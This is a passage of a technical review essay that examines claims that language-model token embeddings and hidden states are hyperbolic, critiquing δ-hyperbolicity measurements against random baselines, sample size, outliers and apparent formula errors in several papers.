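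They also offer a derivation that connects the power law to hyperbolic geometry. It places the tokens in a hyperbolic plane and assumes that their density at radius r is proportional to e^−ζr, with ζ > 0, and that the frequency k of a token falls as e^−r. Changing variables from r to k then gives

$$P(k)\propto k^{\zeta}\cdot k^{-1}=k^{-(1-\zeta)}.$$

The exponent 1 − ζ is always below 1, which doesn't fit the measured 1.9. The derivation probably has a sign error. If the density grows outwards as e^(ζr), as expected in hyperbolic space, the exponent becomes 1 + ζ, and ζ = 0.9 gives the measured value. Even with this correction, the derivation only shows that hyperbolic geometry could produce a power law, because it assumes hyperbolic geometry.

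Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a power law doesn't identify the structure that produced it or guarantee a hierarchy in the embeddings, and that the link between frequency and norm is a correlation. They also note that their data include only arithmetic and commonsense problems, not code or multilingual text, and that scores computed over a whole corpus could differ from scores for single prompts.

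Summaries often omit these caveats. The project page, *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models (HypLoRA)*, lists "strong evidence of hyperbolic structure" among its highlights. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* cites δ values of 0.08 to 0.12 and the frequency pattern as "compelling empirical evidence" that hyperbolic geometry suits language models. Qiao and colleagues, who scored distances between whole models, are more careful. They observe that the few large departures from a tree are consistent with the mixing of model families in their clustering diagram, but say this doesn't establish how the models evolved.

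### Hidden states after the last layer

The last hidden states score 0.23 to 0.34, about three times the scores of the token embeddings. These values are 39% to 58% of the Euclidean maximum, and measuring from a single base point may have missed higher ones. In the workshop paper, Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe both kinds of vector as highly hyperbolic, because 0.34 is much closer to 0 than to 1. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* reports scores for image features that fall from 0.31 to 0.18 as the resolution gets coarser, and similarly interprets the decrease as stronger hyperbolicity.

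The workshop paper also links the score to difficulty. GPT-3.5 solves 87.4% of the MAWPS problems but only 38.9% of those in AQuA, and the average score of the last hidden states is 0.27 for MAWPS and 0.30 for AQuA. To test this within the data, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each problem as easy, medium or hard, and reviewed the disagreements by hand. The score rises from 0.31 on easy problems to 0.33 on hard ones for LLaMA-7B, and from 0.27 to 0.31 for Gemma-7B. They suggest that models struggle to keep the hierarchical structure of harder problems.

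But the score of the token embeddings also rises from easy to hard problems, by 0.01 or 0.02 in all four models, even though a token's embedding doesn't depend on the problem it appears in. Harder problems must therefore differ in which tokens they contain, or in how many, and this could also raise the score of the hidden states. Adding points to a set can never lower its maximum δ. Only 61 of the 2,811 problems are labelled hard, and 52 of those come from AQuA, so the comparison is largely between AQuA and the rest.

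Fine-tuning gives mixed results. In the workshop paper, fine-tuning with LoRA, the Euclidean method on which HypLoRA builds, lowers the score of the last hidden states for both models tested on all four arithmetic collections. For example, the score for LLaMA3-8B on MAWPS falls from 0.23 to 0.18. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that training helps a model learn the hierarchy in the problems.

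The later paper extends the comparison to commonsense questions and to two more methods, DoRA (a variant of LoRA) and HypLoRA. Before fine-tuning, the last hidden states score 0.22 to 0.31 in Gemma-7B and 0.16 to 0.17 in Gemma3-4B. In the 20 comparisons with the original models, LoRA or DoRA lowers the score 5 times, raises it 11 times and leaves it unchanged 4 times, although Yang and colleagues write that the two methods "generally reduce" it. For example, LoRA raises the score of Gemma-7B from 0.22 to 0.32 on WinoGrande, a collection of sentences with ambiguous references. HypLoRA lowers the score in 8 of 10 cases. There is therefore little evidence outside the arithmetic data that successful training generally makes hidden states more tree-like.

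### A map of every layer

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, published in September 2026, extends the measurements to all layers. It covers ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts come from four data sets:

- MATH500: 500 mathematics problems
- HumanEval: 164 programming tasks
- WinoGrande: 1,267 sentences
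- TruthfulQA: 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions

The *Atlas* takes one measurement over the tokens of each prompt at each layer, counting the embedding layer as a layer. The ten models have 298 layers in total, so 2,748 prompts give the 818,904 measurements reported. For each measurement, the *Atlas* draws 2,000 quadruples and computes Euclidean distances. Its Equation 6 defines the score as a sampled estimate of δ divided by the diameter, without the factor 2. The text doesn't specify whether the estimate is the maximum or the mean over the quadruples.

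The table shows the medians for four versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, an instruction-tuned code model, and a mathematics model.

| Data set | Base, embedding layer | Base, middle layers | Base, final layer | Instruct, final | Coder, final | Math, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 | 0.476 | 0.474 | 0.600 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 | 0.539 | 0.438 | 0.694 |
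| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.644 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 | 0.471 | 0.472 | 0.624 |

In every model and data set, the scores stay close to 1 through the middle layers and drop at the end. Among the six larger models, the final medians range from 0.405, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, to 0.694. Model size has little effect. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters changes the pooled final score by −0.029 for the base models and by +0.035 for the mathematical ones.

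The *Atlas* interprets the high scores in the middle layers as a sign that these layers represent many things at once, such as word identity, syntax and context, which don't fit into a single tree. On this account, the final layers compress the information to what is needed for the next prediction, and the result is more tree-like.

### Scores that no distances can produce

These values can't be what Equation 6 defines. Without the factor 2, the maximum for Euclidean distances is 0.293, but the lowest median in the paper's tables is 0.310. The value for the middle layers is 0.995, almost twice the maximum of 0.5 for arbitrary metrics.

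If the code multiplies by 2 and the equation omits the factor, the maximum for Euclidean distances is 0.586. Most of the larger models' final-layer medians would fall within this limit, but 7 of the 24 would still be too high, as would the middle-layer values.

The scores also differ from the earlier measurements. Without the factor 2, the token embeddings of Yang and colleagues score 0.03 to 0.06. The *Atlas* reports medians of 0.31 to 0.91 for the embedding layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same kind of data with the same kind of distance. For the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the workshop values come to 0.12 to 0.13, while the *Atlas* reports 0.41 to 0.45 for the instruction-tuned version. The prompts and some of the models differ, and using a single base point could make the earlier values too low by a factor of up to 2, but the gaps are larger than twofold. In the workshop paper, the last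 layer always scores higher than the embeddings, but in the *Atlas* it scores lower on three of the four data sets for Qwen2.5-7B.

One possible cause is a different choice of distance. With squared Euclidean distances and the factor 2, the maximum is 1, but four points reach it only if they form a square, so nearly every prompt would have to produce an almost perfect square in the middle layers. Cosine distance has the same problem, and the *Atlas* reports cosine results separately for one experiment, so the main results presumably don't use it.

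An error in the formula is a better candidate. If the code subtracts the smallest of the three sums from the largest, it computes (L − S)/2 instead of (L − M)/2. Divided by the diameter, (L − S)/2 has a maximum of exactly 1 for any metric, reached when the four points form two coincident pairs separated by the diameter.

Repeated words produce such pairs at the embedding layer. If a prompt contains "the" twice and "of" twice, both copies of each word have the same vector, so the three sums are 0, 2d and 2d, where d is the distance between the embeddings of "the" and "of". The correct δ is 0, but the wrong formula gives d, which may be close to the diameter because most token embeddings are about equally far apart. This would explain why the embedding layer scores about 0.9 on three data sets but only 0.31 on TruthfulQA, whose short questions rarely repeat two different words. It would also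 explain why the middle half of the MATH500 prompts ranges from 0.384 to 0.908, since only some problems contain two repeated words.

The middle layers would score close to 1 under this formula if each prompt had two vectors that were much longer than the rest and close to each other. These two vectors and any two ordinary tokens would then form a quadruple of two tight pairs that are far apart. The correct δ_rel would be close to 0, so the middle layers would be the most tree-like part of the network, the opposite of the published reading.

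This explanation is a guess, and another error might also explain the scores. The code would settle the question, but the paper doesn't link to it. Until someone repeats the calculation, the scores can't be used as values of δ, and no measurement supports the account of competing structures in the middle layers.

### What remains of the comparison between models

Differences between models can still be informative if the code applied the same calculation to all of them. The clearest difference is on HumanEval, where the median is 0.676 for the base model and 0.438 for the coder model. The *Atlas* describes this as code prompts becoming tree-like in a model trained on code.

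Part of the gap comes from instruction tuning, which the coder model also received. The instruction-tuned model without extra code training scores 0.539, so 0.137 of the difference appears with instruction tuning alone, and code training can account for at most about 0.10. The mathematical model doesn't show a matching effect, since it scores higher than the base model on MATH500 (0.600 against 0.549).

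The *Atlas* also compared the base and coder models on code they wrote themselves. Each model completed 50 HumanEval prompts, and the paper scored the hidden states for the prompt, the completion and both together. The coder model's score was lower for all 50 prompts, 45 of the completions and 48 of the combined texts. For the completions, the median was 0.423 for the coder model and 0.676 for the base model. The difference of −0.254 became −0.356 with cosine distance and −0.308 after scaling every vector to length 1, so differences in vector length alone do not explain it.

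The coder model's completions were also longer, with a median of 208 tokens against 142, but the two models' scores differ by a similar amount on the prompts, which were identical. In the main data, the *Atlas* divides each data set's prompts into four groups by length and finds that HumanEval and WinoGrande still score higher than MATH500 for the base model, so length doesn't explain the main differences.

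These results are good evidence that the two models arrange the tokens of the same program differently in the final layer, but they don't establish which arrangement is closer to a tree. If the code does compute (L − S)/2, the lower score would mean that the coder model has less nested structure than the base model.

The *Atlas* also tested an untrained network with random weights as a control, which could show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture and how much from learning. The paper mentions this control only among its limitations, as "initial evidence" that the scores depend on learned weights as well as on architecture. The control covers one architecture, one random initialisation and two data sets, and the paper gives no scores for it.

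## Do data without any hierarchy get the same low score?

Points without any hierarchy also get a low score if they have enough dimensions. Gilbert and Yim show this with random points in Euclidean space. They draw each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and scale the points so that a typical vector has length 1. As the number of dimensions grows, the four-point δ tends to 0 while the distances between points tend to √2, so δ_rel also tends to 0. The space is flat, but Gilbert and Yim warn that anyone who saw only the low δ might conclude that the points came from a hyperbolic space.

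### Why random points look like a star tree

The squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. If the coordinates are standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), each squared difference averages 2, so the squared distance in D dimensions averages 2D. When D is large, the random deviations of the individual terms largely cancel, so the distance is close to √(2D). Its standard deviation stays at about 1 as D grows.

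In two dimensions, the average distance is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so some pairs are many times further apart than others. In 4,096 dimensions, the average is 90.5 but the standard deviation is still about 1, so about 95% of the distances lie between 88.5 and 92.5, an effect called distance concentration.

Points at nearly equal distances resemble the tips of a star tree. A star whose arms all have length 45 would reproduce almost every distance in the 4,096-dimensional example to within 4%. Nearly equal distances also limit the score directly. If the smallest distance in a set is 97% of the largest, each of the three sums of distances for a quadruple lies between 1.94 and 2 diameters, so δ_rel can't exceed 0.06 whatever the points represent.

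### Low δ with fat triangles

Three random points in 4,096 dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle with sides of about 90. The middle of each side is about 39 away from the other two sides, so the triangle is as fat as any other equilateral triangle of that size. Four such points have a mean δ of only 0.42, as the calculation below shows. (Gilbert and Yim give √2/2, or 0.71, as the limit for all four of their measures of fatness when the sides are √2. That is right for three of them, but the thickness used here would be 0.61.)

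In a complete space, the maximum δ and the maximum thickness of triangles can't differ this much, because each bounds the other. The proof applies the four-point condition to points along the sides of a triangle, but a random sample contains almost no such points. The vectors in the example have a length of about 64, while the midpoint between two of them has a length of about 45, far shorter than any vector in the sample. If we take three of the points and add the midpoint between two of them, the three sums become 1.87, 1.5 and 1.5 times the side length, and δ_rel rises from nearly 0 to 0.37.

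For averages over random points, Gilbert and Yim prove that the mean δ is at most twice the mean thickness of triangles, so triangles that are thin on average imply a low mean δ. The converse is false. Their counterexamples are graphs with n hubs and a separate path of about 2√n steps between every pair of hubs. Four random nodes almost always lie on four different paths with no hub in common. The shortest route between two of them goes from each node to its nearest hub and then along the path between those hubs. The distance is therefore the sum of one number for each node and a constant, as in a star, so δ is exactly 0.

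The exceptions are about 1/n of the quadruples, and their δ is at most of order √n, so the mean δ shrinks towards 0 as n grows. But a typical triangle has three long paths as its sides, and its thickness grows like √n.

Gilbert and Yim find the same gap between mean δ and triangle thickness in ordinary random graphs. In a random regular graph, every node has the same number of links, and the links are otherwise random. With three links per node, the mean δ stays below about 4 however many nodes the graph has. But the thickness of most triangles grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes and approaches half the diameter, which is the maximum. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, which links each pair of nodes independently with the same small probability, the mean δ grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of nodes. But if the nodes have at least 4.67 links on average, the typical thickness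 grows in proportion to that logarithm.

The proof for regular graphs bounds the mean δ by about twice the standard deviation of the distances, which stays small as the graph grows. The proof barely depends on how the nodes are linked, so the same bound applies to any data set. If the standard deviation of the distances is 1% of the diameter, the mean δ_rel can't be much above 0.04, whether or not the data have a hierarchy.

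Another of their examples works even in low dimensions and with unequal distances. If the data consist of only three distinct points, each repeated many times, then any four points include a repeat, and δ is 0. Similarly, vectors for three unrelated topics would score close to 0 if each topic formed a tight cluster, wherever the clusters were. The score would not show whether the clusters contained smaller groups.

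### How low a random set scores at the width of a language model

We can calculate the size of the effect for standard Gaussian points. Write the squared length of a vector x as D + a_x, so that a_x is its deviation from the average. The squared distance between x and y is then 2D + a_x + a_y − 2x·y, where x·y is the dot product. The last three terms are small compared with 2D, so to first order

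$$d(x,y)\approx\sqrt{2D}+\frac{a_x+a_y}{2\sqrt{2D}}-\frac{x\cdot y}{\sqrt{2D}} .$$

Each of the three sums for a quadruple includes every point once, so the length terms a_x are the same in all three and don't affect the gap between them, just as the outer edges didn't in the four-animal tree. The sums differ only in their dot products. The dot product of two random vectors has a standard deviation of √D, so two of them added together and divided by √(2D) have a standard deviation of 1. Each sum then behaves like 2√(2D), plus a term shared by all three, plus its own independent normal number with standard deviation 1.

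The largest of three such numbers exceeds the middle one by 0.846 on average. Half of that is the mean δ, 0.42, which doesn't depend on the dimension. The diameter does, and dividing by √(2D) gives

$$\text{mean }\delta_{\mathrm{rel}}\approx\frac{0.846}{\sqrt{2D}}\approx\frac{0.6}{\sqrt D}.$$

At D = 4,096 this is 0.009. But published scores for token embeddings are usually maxima, so the fair comparison is with the largest value in a random set. Fifty points have 230,300 quadruples. L − M can exceed a value t only if one sum exceeds the average of the other two by more than t, and this difference has a standard deviation of √1.5, or 1.22. Any of the three sums may be the largest, so there are 690,900 differences. About one normal number in 690,900 lies more than 4.68 standard deviations above the mean, which is a gap of 5.7 here. Dividing by 90.5 gives a maximum δ_rel of about 0.06.

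This is a union bound, which adds the probabilities for all quadruples as if no two of them overlapped, so it tends to overestimate the maximum slightly. The same method shows that the maximum exceeds 0.07 with probability below 5%.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Mean δ_rel | Maximum δ_rel, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32.0 | 0.026 | 0.18 |
| 1,280 | 50.6 | 0.017 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.009 | 0.06 |
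| 16,384 | 181.0 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The table uses the typical distance in place of the diameter. The diameter is about 4% larger at 4,096 dimensions and about 10% larger at 512, so the true scores are lower by about the same percentages. With cosine distance, the table's scores double, to 0.019 and 0.13 at 4,096 dimensions.

Yang and colleagues report scores of 0.06 to 0.10 for the token embeddings of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which both have 4,096 dimensions. A random set of 50 vectors would score about the same or slightly lower. Checking only the 18,424 quadruples that contain one given point still gives an estimate of 0.056, so using a single base point hardly matters. The published values are therefore no evidence that these embeddings are more tree-like than random vectors of the same dimension.

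### Real embeddings use fewer dimensions

The calculation assumes 50 distinct points whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Real embeddings are anisotropic, which means that they spread out more in some directions than in others. To allow for this, let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal directions of the data. If the points are still Gaussian, the derivation goes through with D replaced by the effective dimension

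$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective dimension equals D when all the variances are equal and is otherwise smaller, sometimes much smaller. If 40 of 4,096 directions held half of the total variance, it would be about 160. A random set with those variances would have a maximum δ_rel of roughly 0.3, so token embeddings that scored 0.08 would be much closer to a tree than the random set.

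The comparison with LLaMA therefore depends on the effective dimension of its embeddings. Random vectors would score 0.10 with an effective dimension of about 1,600, and 0.08 with about 2,600. If the true effective dimension is much lower than these values, the published scores are lower than random vectors would produce, and something other than distance concentration must explain them. Yang and colleagues cite IsoScore, which measures how evenly embeddings use the available directions. If papers reported a measure like this beside each δ, readers would know which row of the table to compare that δ with.

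Yang and colleagues also cite work showing that token embeddings gather in a narrow cone during training, which is a form of anisotropy. If this happens because all the vectors contain the same large component, that component does not affect Euclidean distances, or a score computed from them, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. It does change the angles between vectors, and therefore a score based on cosine distance.

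At the other extreme, a single direction may dominate. The transformers behind these language models often have outlier dimensions, coordinates with unusually large values. According to research that Yang and colleagues cite, these dimensions correlate with token frequency. If one such coordinate were much larger than the rest, the embeddings would lie close to a straight line. Points on a line have δ = 0, so the score would be near 0 although the effective dimension would be near 1. The formula above doesn't apply here because it assumes that the variance is spread over many directions. Random data therefore score low without any hierarchy, both in very many dimensions and when they are almost one-dimensional, with higher scores in between.

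### Vectors of unequal length

Token embeddings differ in length, so their distances are less equal than those of Gaussian points. This raises the score much less than one might expect. Take four vectors at right angles to each other with lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their distances range from 2.24 to 5, and the three sums are

- lengths 1 and 2, plus lengths 3 and 4: 2.236 + 5.000 = 7.236
- lengths 1 and 3, plus lengths 2 and 4: 3.162 + 4.472 = 7.634
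- lengths 1 and 4, plus lengths 2 and 3: 4.123 + 3.606 = 7.729

The gap between the two largest sums is 0.094, and dividing it by the diameter of 5 gives a δ_rel of 0.019. Although the largest distance is more than twice the smallest, the set scores almost as low as a perfect tree.

The score is low because the squared distance between two perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths. In each pairing, the two squared distances therefore add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, split as 5 + 25, 10 + 20 or 13 + 17. If δ were computed from squared distances, the three sums would be equal and δ would be 0. Taking square roots makes the sums unequal, but only slightly when the splits are fairly even.

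Mutually perpendicular vectors have a low δ_rel whatever their lengths. The highest value for four such vectors is about 0.082, which occurs when their lengths are in the ratio 0 : 1 : 1 : 2.4, so any larger set will also score below 0.083. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a low score could be an artefact of high dimension even if the distances in the data set vary widely.

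Yang and colleagues measured smaller differences in length than those in the example. Four perpendicular vectors with the mean lengths of their four word groups in LLaMA3-8B have a δ_rel of about 0.007.

Unequal lengths can also produce what looks like a branch. In the example, the sum of distances within pairs is smallest, by about 0.4, when the two short vectors are paired together and the two long ones are paired together. A tree fitted to these distances would separate the short vectors from the long ones by an inner branch about 0.2 long, or 4% of the diameter. In a language model, this branch would separate frequent tokens from rare ones, because frequent tokens have shorter embeddings. It would come only from length and wouldn't mean that the frequent tokens were related. With the LLaMA3-8B lengths, the branch would be about 0.5% of the diameter, so anyone looking for real branches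 should expect at least this much from length alone.

### The same effect in curved spaces

Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er (2025), in *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings*, tested how δ changes with dimension before they interpreted their own scores. They train neural networks to classify DNA sequences, and they wanted to know whether the networks' embeddings reflect the sequences' evolutionary tree. They doubted that the spheres and Poincaré discs earlier papers used as references were a fair comparison, because those are two-dimensional and embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more.

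They drew random points from Gaussian distributions adapted to spaces with curvatures of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Negative curvature means hyperbolic space, 0 means Euclidean space, and positive curvature means a sphere. They measured distances along the space itself and followed the usual procedure with 1,000 points and one base point. At every curvature, both the maximum and the average δ fell as the dimension rose. Going from two dimensions to between 200 and 1,000 lowered the values by as much as 0.2 in hyperbolic space, and by even more in Euclidean space and on spheres.

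Khan and colleagues' name for this, "emergent hyperbolicity", is misleading because spheres also get low scores. A sphere has positive curvature in any number of dimensions, so its low scores can't come from negative curvature. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly all about 90° apart, and nearly equal distances are enough to lower δ. By the calculation above, 50 points drawn uniformly at random from a sphere in 1,000 dimensions should have a maximum δ_rel of about 0.16. The reference value of 0.99 that Yang and colleagues give for a sphere is therefore far too high to compare with embeddings that have thousands of dimensions.

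For a fairer test, Khan and colleagues compared the δ values of each genome data set with those of Gaussian points with the same number of dimensions. They took the genome embeddings from the last layer of ordinary Euclidean networks. The genome values were significantly lower than the Gaussian ones in 25 of 43 data sets, which they take as support for the idea that genome data are innately hyperbolic.

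This is better evidence than a low score alone, because a Gaussian set with equal variance in all directions has the highest effective dimension possible for its width. Uneven variance spread over many directions would raise the score, so it can't explain a score below this baseline. But the significance test too easily finds differences significant. It treats the δ values from each set of 1,000 points as independent, although they all come from the same points, and there are about half a million of them, so even a tiny difference passes the test.

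Clustering by class could also produce a score below the baseline, without any evolutionary tree. Many of the networks learn to distinguish two classes, such as sequences that contain a certain genetic element and sequences that don't. Successful training tends to separate the classes into two clusters, and two tight clusters have a δ close to 0. The data set with the highest maximum δ_rel, 0.50, has nine classes, which are variants of the Covid virus. That fits this explanation, but the seven two-class data sets on mobile genetic elements and pseudogenes range from 0.08 to 0.40, so the number of classes can't be the only cause.

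Khan and colleagues also tested three language models trained on DNA. Two of them, HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2, had significantly lower δ values than Gaussian points of the same dimension, while the third, NT-500M, had higher values. They note that NT-500M's embeddings have more dimensions, and suggest that hyperbolicity may matter less in large models. The extra dimensions could also have lowered the baseline, since the δ of Gaussian points falls as the number of dimensions grows. A wider model doesn't necessarily spread its embeddings over proportionally more directions. If its effective dimension grows more slowly than its number of dimensions, its δ will rise relative to the baseline even if its embeddings are just as tree-like.

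### Audio layers far below a random baseline

The strongest evidence that dimension alone doesn't explain a low δ comes from a model that processes speech. In *HyPASE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Qwen2-Audio, a language model with an audio encoder, to recognise emotions in speech. They measured δ for the encoder's layers, which have 1,280 dimensions, and for random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension. In every layer they sampled, δ was much lower for the audio vectors, ranging from 0.014 times the random vectors' value in layer 15 to 0.273 times in layer 27. They conclude that the representations in layer 15 are about 70 times closer to hyperbolic geometry than random vectors, and that hyperbolic structure is present throughout the encoder.

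If these are ratios of δ_rel, distance concentration can't explain them, because distances between the random vectors are the most concentrated. But Jin and colleagues describe the baseline only as Gaussian vectors of the same dimension. They don't mention dividing δ by the diameter or matching the vectors' lengths, and without one of these steps the ratio depends on units.

The raw mean δ of standard Gaussian points is 0.42 in any high dimension, and it scales with the distances between points. In 1,280 dimensions, standard Gaussian points are about 50.6 apart, so random vectors 0.7 and 13.8 apart would have ratios of 0.014 and 0.273. Layers with no structure could therefore produce both reported extremes if their scales differed by a factor of about 20. Measuring the typical distance within each layer would show whether this happened.

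If Jin and colleagues did divide by the diameter, their scores are very low. They don't give the number of points, but with 50 points the maximum δ_rel of the baseline would be about 0.11, so the audio layers would score between 0.002 and 0.03. The last hidden states of the text models that Yang and colleagues measured score 0.23 to 0.34, at least seven times as high. A gap this large is more likely to come from a difference in scaling than from a difference between audio and text, though the two may well differ.

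Even properly scaled ratios would show only that the audio vectors differ from Gaussian ones. A hierarchy of emotional cues could cause this difference, but so could a dominant direction or a few tight clusters. For example, an encoder layer that separated speech from silence very clearly would place its vectors in two groups and have a δ close to 0. Comparison with Gaussian vectors that have equal variance in every direction can't distinguish these cases from a tree, because those vectors have neither clusters nor a dominant direction.

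## How do sample size, choice of points, outliers and noise move the estimate?

A random baseline is comparable with a language model's embeddings only if both sets contain the same number of points, because adding points can raise the maximum four-point δ but never lower it. Each new point adds quadruples and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The mean δ does not have this bias. The table extends the earlier calculation for standard Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions to sets of different sizes.

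| Points | Quadruples | Maximum δ_rel | Mean δ_rel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,845 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 230,300 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 65 million | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 41 billion | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The maximum nearly doubles as the set grows from 20 to 1,000 points, although every set comes from the same distribution. In other data, δ_rel can fall as the set grows, because a new point may increase the diameter without adding a quadruple that raises δ.

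### Sampled quadruples miss the worst ones

A sampled maximum tends to fall further below the true one when fewer quadruples are drawn. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* samples 2,000 for each prompt and layer. If one quadruple in 10,000 reaches a certain δ, a sample of that size has an 82% chance of missing all of them, and it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. For the 1,000 Gaussian points in the table, 2,000 random quadruples would give a maximum δ_rel of about 0.05 instead of 0.09. A sampled maximum is in effect a high percentile of the four-point δ, and papers would be clearer if they reported it as one.

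A few thousand quadruples are enough to estimate the mean. With Euclidean distances, every quadruple has a δ_rel between 0 and 0.586, so the standard deviation is at most 0.293. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of quadruples drawn, so with 2,000 quadruples it is at most 0.007.

The choice of points adds a separate error, because all the quadruples are drawn from the same set of points. If we average over all quadruples of n random points and treat the diameter as fixed, the standard error is at most 2 × 0.293/√n, which is 0.019 for 1,000 points and 0.083 for 50. Drawing more quadruples from the same 50 points doesn't reduce this error, so researchers have to repeat the calculation with fresh points.

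Some published averages of δ are taken over pairs of points instead of quadruples. Khan and colleagues describe theirs as the mean entry of the matrix (A⊗A) − A for one base point, where each pair's entry is already a maximum over every possible third point. For the square, the three pairs have the entries 0.414, 0 and 0, which average 0.138, while the only quadruple has a δ of 0.414. Adding points can raise the existing entries but can't lower them, so this average has the same kind of bias as the maximum. Their comparison with Gaussian points is still fair in this respect because they use 1,000 points throughout. They also divide this average by the mean distance instead of the diameter, which makes the result less dependent on a single extreme pair.

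### Batch size and curvature plots

Houedry and colleagues tested their batched estimate of δ on a co-authorship network of 1,025 computer scientists with doctorates. The network's exact δ is 6.5. The estimate was far from this value with batches of four points, but approached it with larger batches, even when there were only a moderate number of them. Batch size therefore mattered more than the number of batches.

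Houedry and colleagues explain this by the number of quadruples. Fifty batches of four points contain 50 quadruples, while fifty batches of 32 contain about 1.8 million, because each batch has 35,960. Large batches also take little computation, because 32 points have only 496 distances between them. But they are no better at finding one particular quadruple than drawing the same number of quadruples separately. If δ depended on four specific points in this network, 50 batches of 32 would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of including all four in the same batch.

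Their estimate can also be too high because it is smoothed. With n points and smoothing parameter λ, it can exceed the true δ by up to 4 ln(n)/λ. For the co-authorship network, this limit is 0.03 at λ = 1,000, the value they used when they varied the number of batches. At λ = 1 the limit is 28, more than four times the true δ, so a smoothed estimate means little unless the paper reports λ.

To avoid relying on the maximum δ, Kennedy and colleagues plot the mean δ against quadruple size, much as they plot triangle thickness against triangle size. They measure a quadruple's size by the shorter of the two distances in the smallest sum, S, because, by the triangle inequality, δ never exceeds this distance. They sample quadruples until the standard error at each size is negligible. As with triangles, the curve keeps rising on a flat grid, but on a hyperbolic grid it flattens at the same height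 however large the grid is.

A curve can also flatten because the graph is finite. Kennedy and colleagues show this with random graphs of 128 to 65,536 nodes that have about three links per node. Each graph's curve rises and then falls. The fall is a boundary effect, because the peak gets higher as the graphs grow, but in any single graph the fall looks like hyperbolicity.

Their four-point plot uses only distances, so it would work for embeddings too, but it needs quadruples of very different sizes. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian example, the distances are so similar that nearly all the quadruples would fall into a narrow strip, and the plot couldn't show whether δ grows with size.

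### Which tokens go into the set

Prompt length alone can change the maximum δ_rel. In the Gaussian table, going from 50 to 200 tokens raises the maximum by 0.02, as much as the largest difference Yang and colleagues found between the token embeddings of easy and hard problems. Drawing the same number of tokens from every prompt would remove this effect.

Repeated tokens affect only the mean δ. At the embedding layer, any quadruple that contains two copies of a token has δ = 0. In a prompt of ten different tokens used twice each, 31% of quadruples contain a repeat. With 50 different tokens used twice each, 6% do. In later layers the copies usually have different vectors because their contexts differ. The mean δ can therefore rise after the embedding layer just because these zeros disappear.

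The source of the tokens also matters. Running text contains mostly frequent tokens, while a uniform draw from the vocabulary list contains mostly rare ones. Training has barely changed the embeddings of some rare tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) checked which tokens behave unusually at the start of a text and found a small group of exceptions to the general pattern. These are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings are still close to their random starting values. In Qwen2.5-7B the group contains 2,477 of the 152,064 tokens, so a uniform sample of 1,000 would include about 16 of them.

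Choosing tokens from a taxonomy can by itself lower the mean δ, because tightly clustered tokens give a low δ wherever the clusters lie. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of animals, tools, foods, colours and countries, and each group forms a tight cluster. About 81% of the quadruples then contain two tokens from the same group, which brings their δ close to 0. With ten groups, about half do. A low mean δ is therefore not evidence of how the groups are arranged, such as whether animals are closer to foods than to tools.

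### One distant point

A single outlier can make any set look like a tree. Take the square with side 1, whose δ_rel of 0.586 is the Euclidean maximum, and add a fifth point that is 100 units from every corner. The square is still there, so the maximum δ is still at least 0.414. A quadruple made of the new point and three corners has the sums 101, 101 and 101.414, which give a δ of only 0.207. The maximum δ is therefore unchanged, but the diameter has grown from 1.414 to 100, and

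$$\delta_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{2\times0.414}{100}\approx0.008 .$$

This set is almost perfectly tree-like by the usual reading, although four of its five points are arranged in the least tree-like way possible. If the code uses the outlier as its single base point, the score halves again to 0.004. Dividing by the median distance, which is still 1.414, would give 0.586 as before.

The same problem appears in Kennedy and colleagues' measurements of real networks. The table compares two networks of web pages, one from Google and one from the Berkeley and Stanford websites, with California's road network. The maxima come from sampled quadruples.

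| Network | Diameter | Mean distance | Maximum δ | Mean δ | 2 × maximum δ / diameter | 2 × mean δ / mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google web pages | 24 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.234 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Berkeley and Stanford pages | 208 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 0.306 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| California roads | 850 | 312.8 | 208.5 | 40.99 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The two web networks have the same maximum δ and similar mean distances, but their δ_rel values differ by a factor of nearly nine because some pages in the Berkeley and Stanford network are 208 links apart. The Berkeley and Stanford network is slightly less tree-like than Google's on the measure based on means. Both measures clearly separate the road network from the two web networks.

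### The first token in the middle layers

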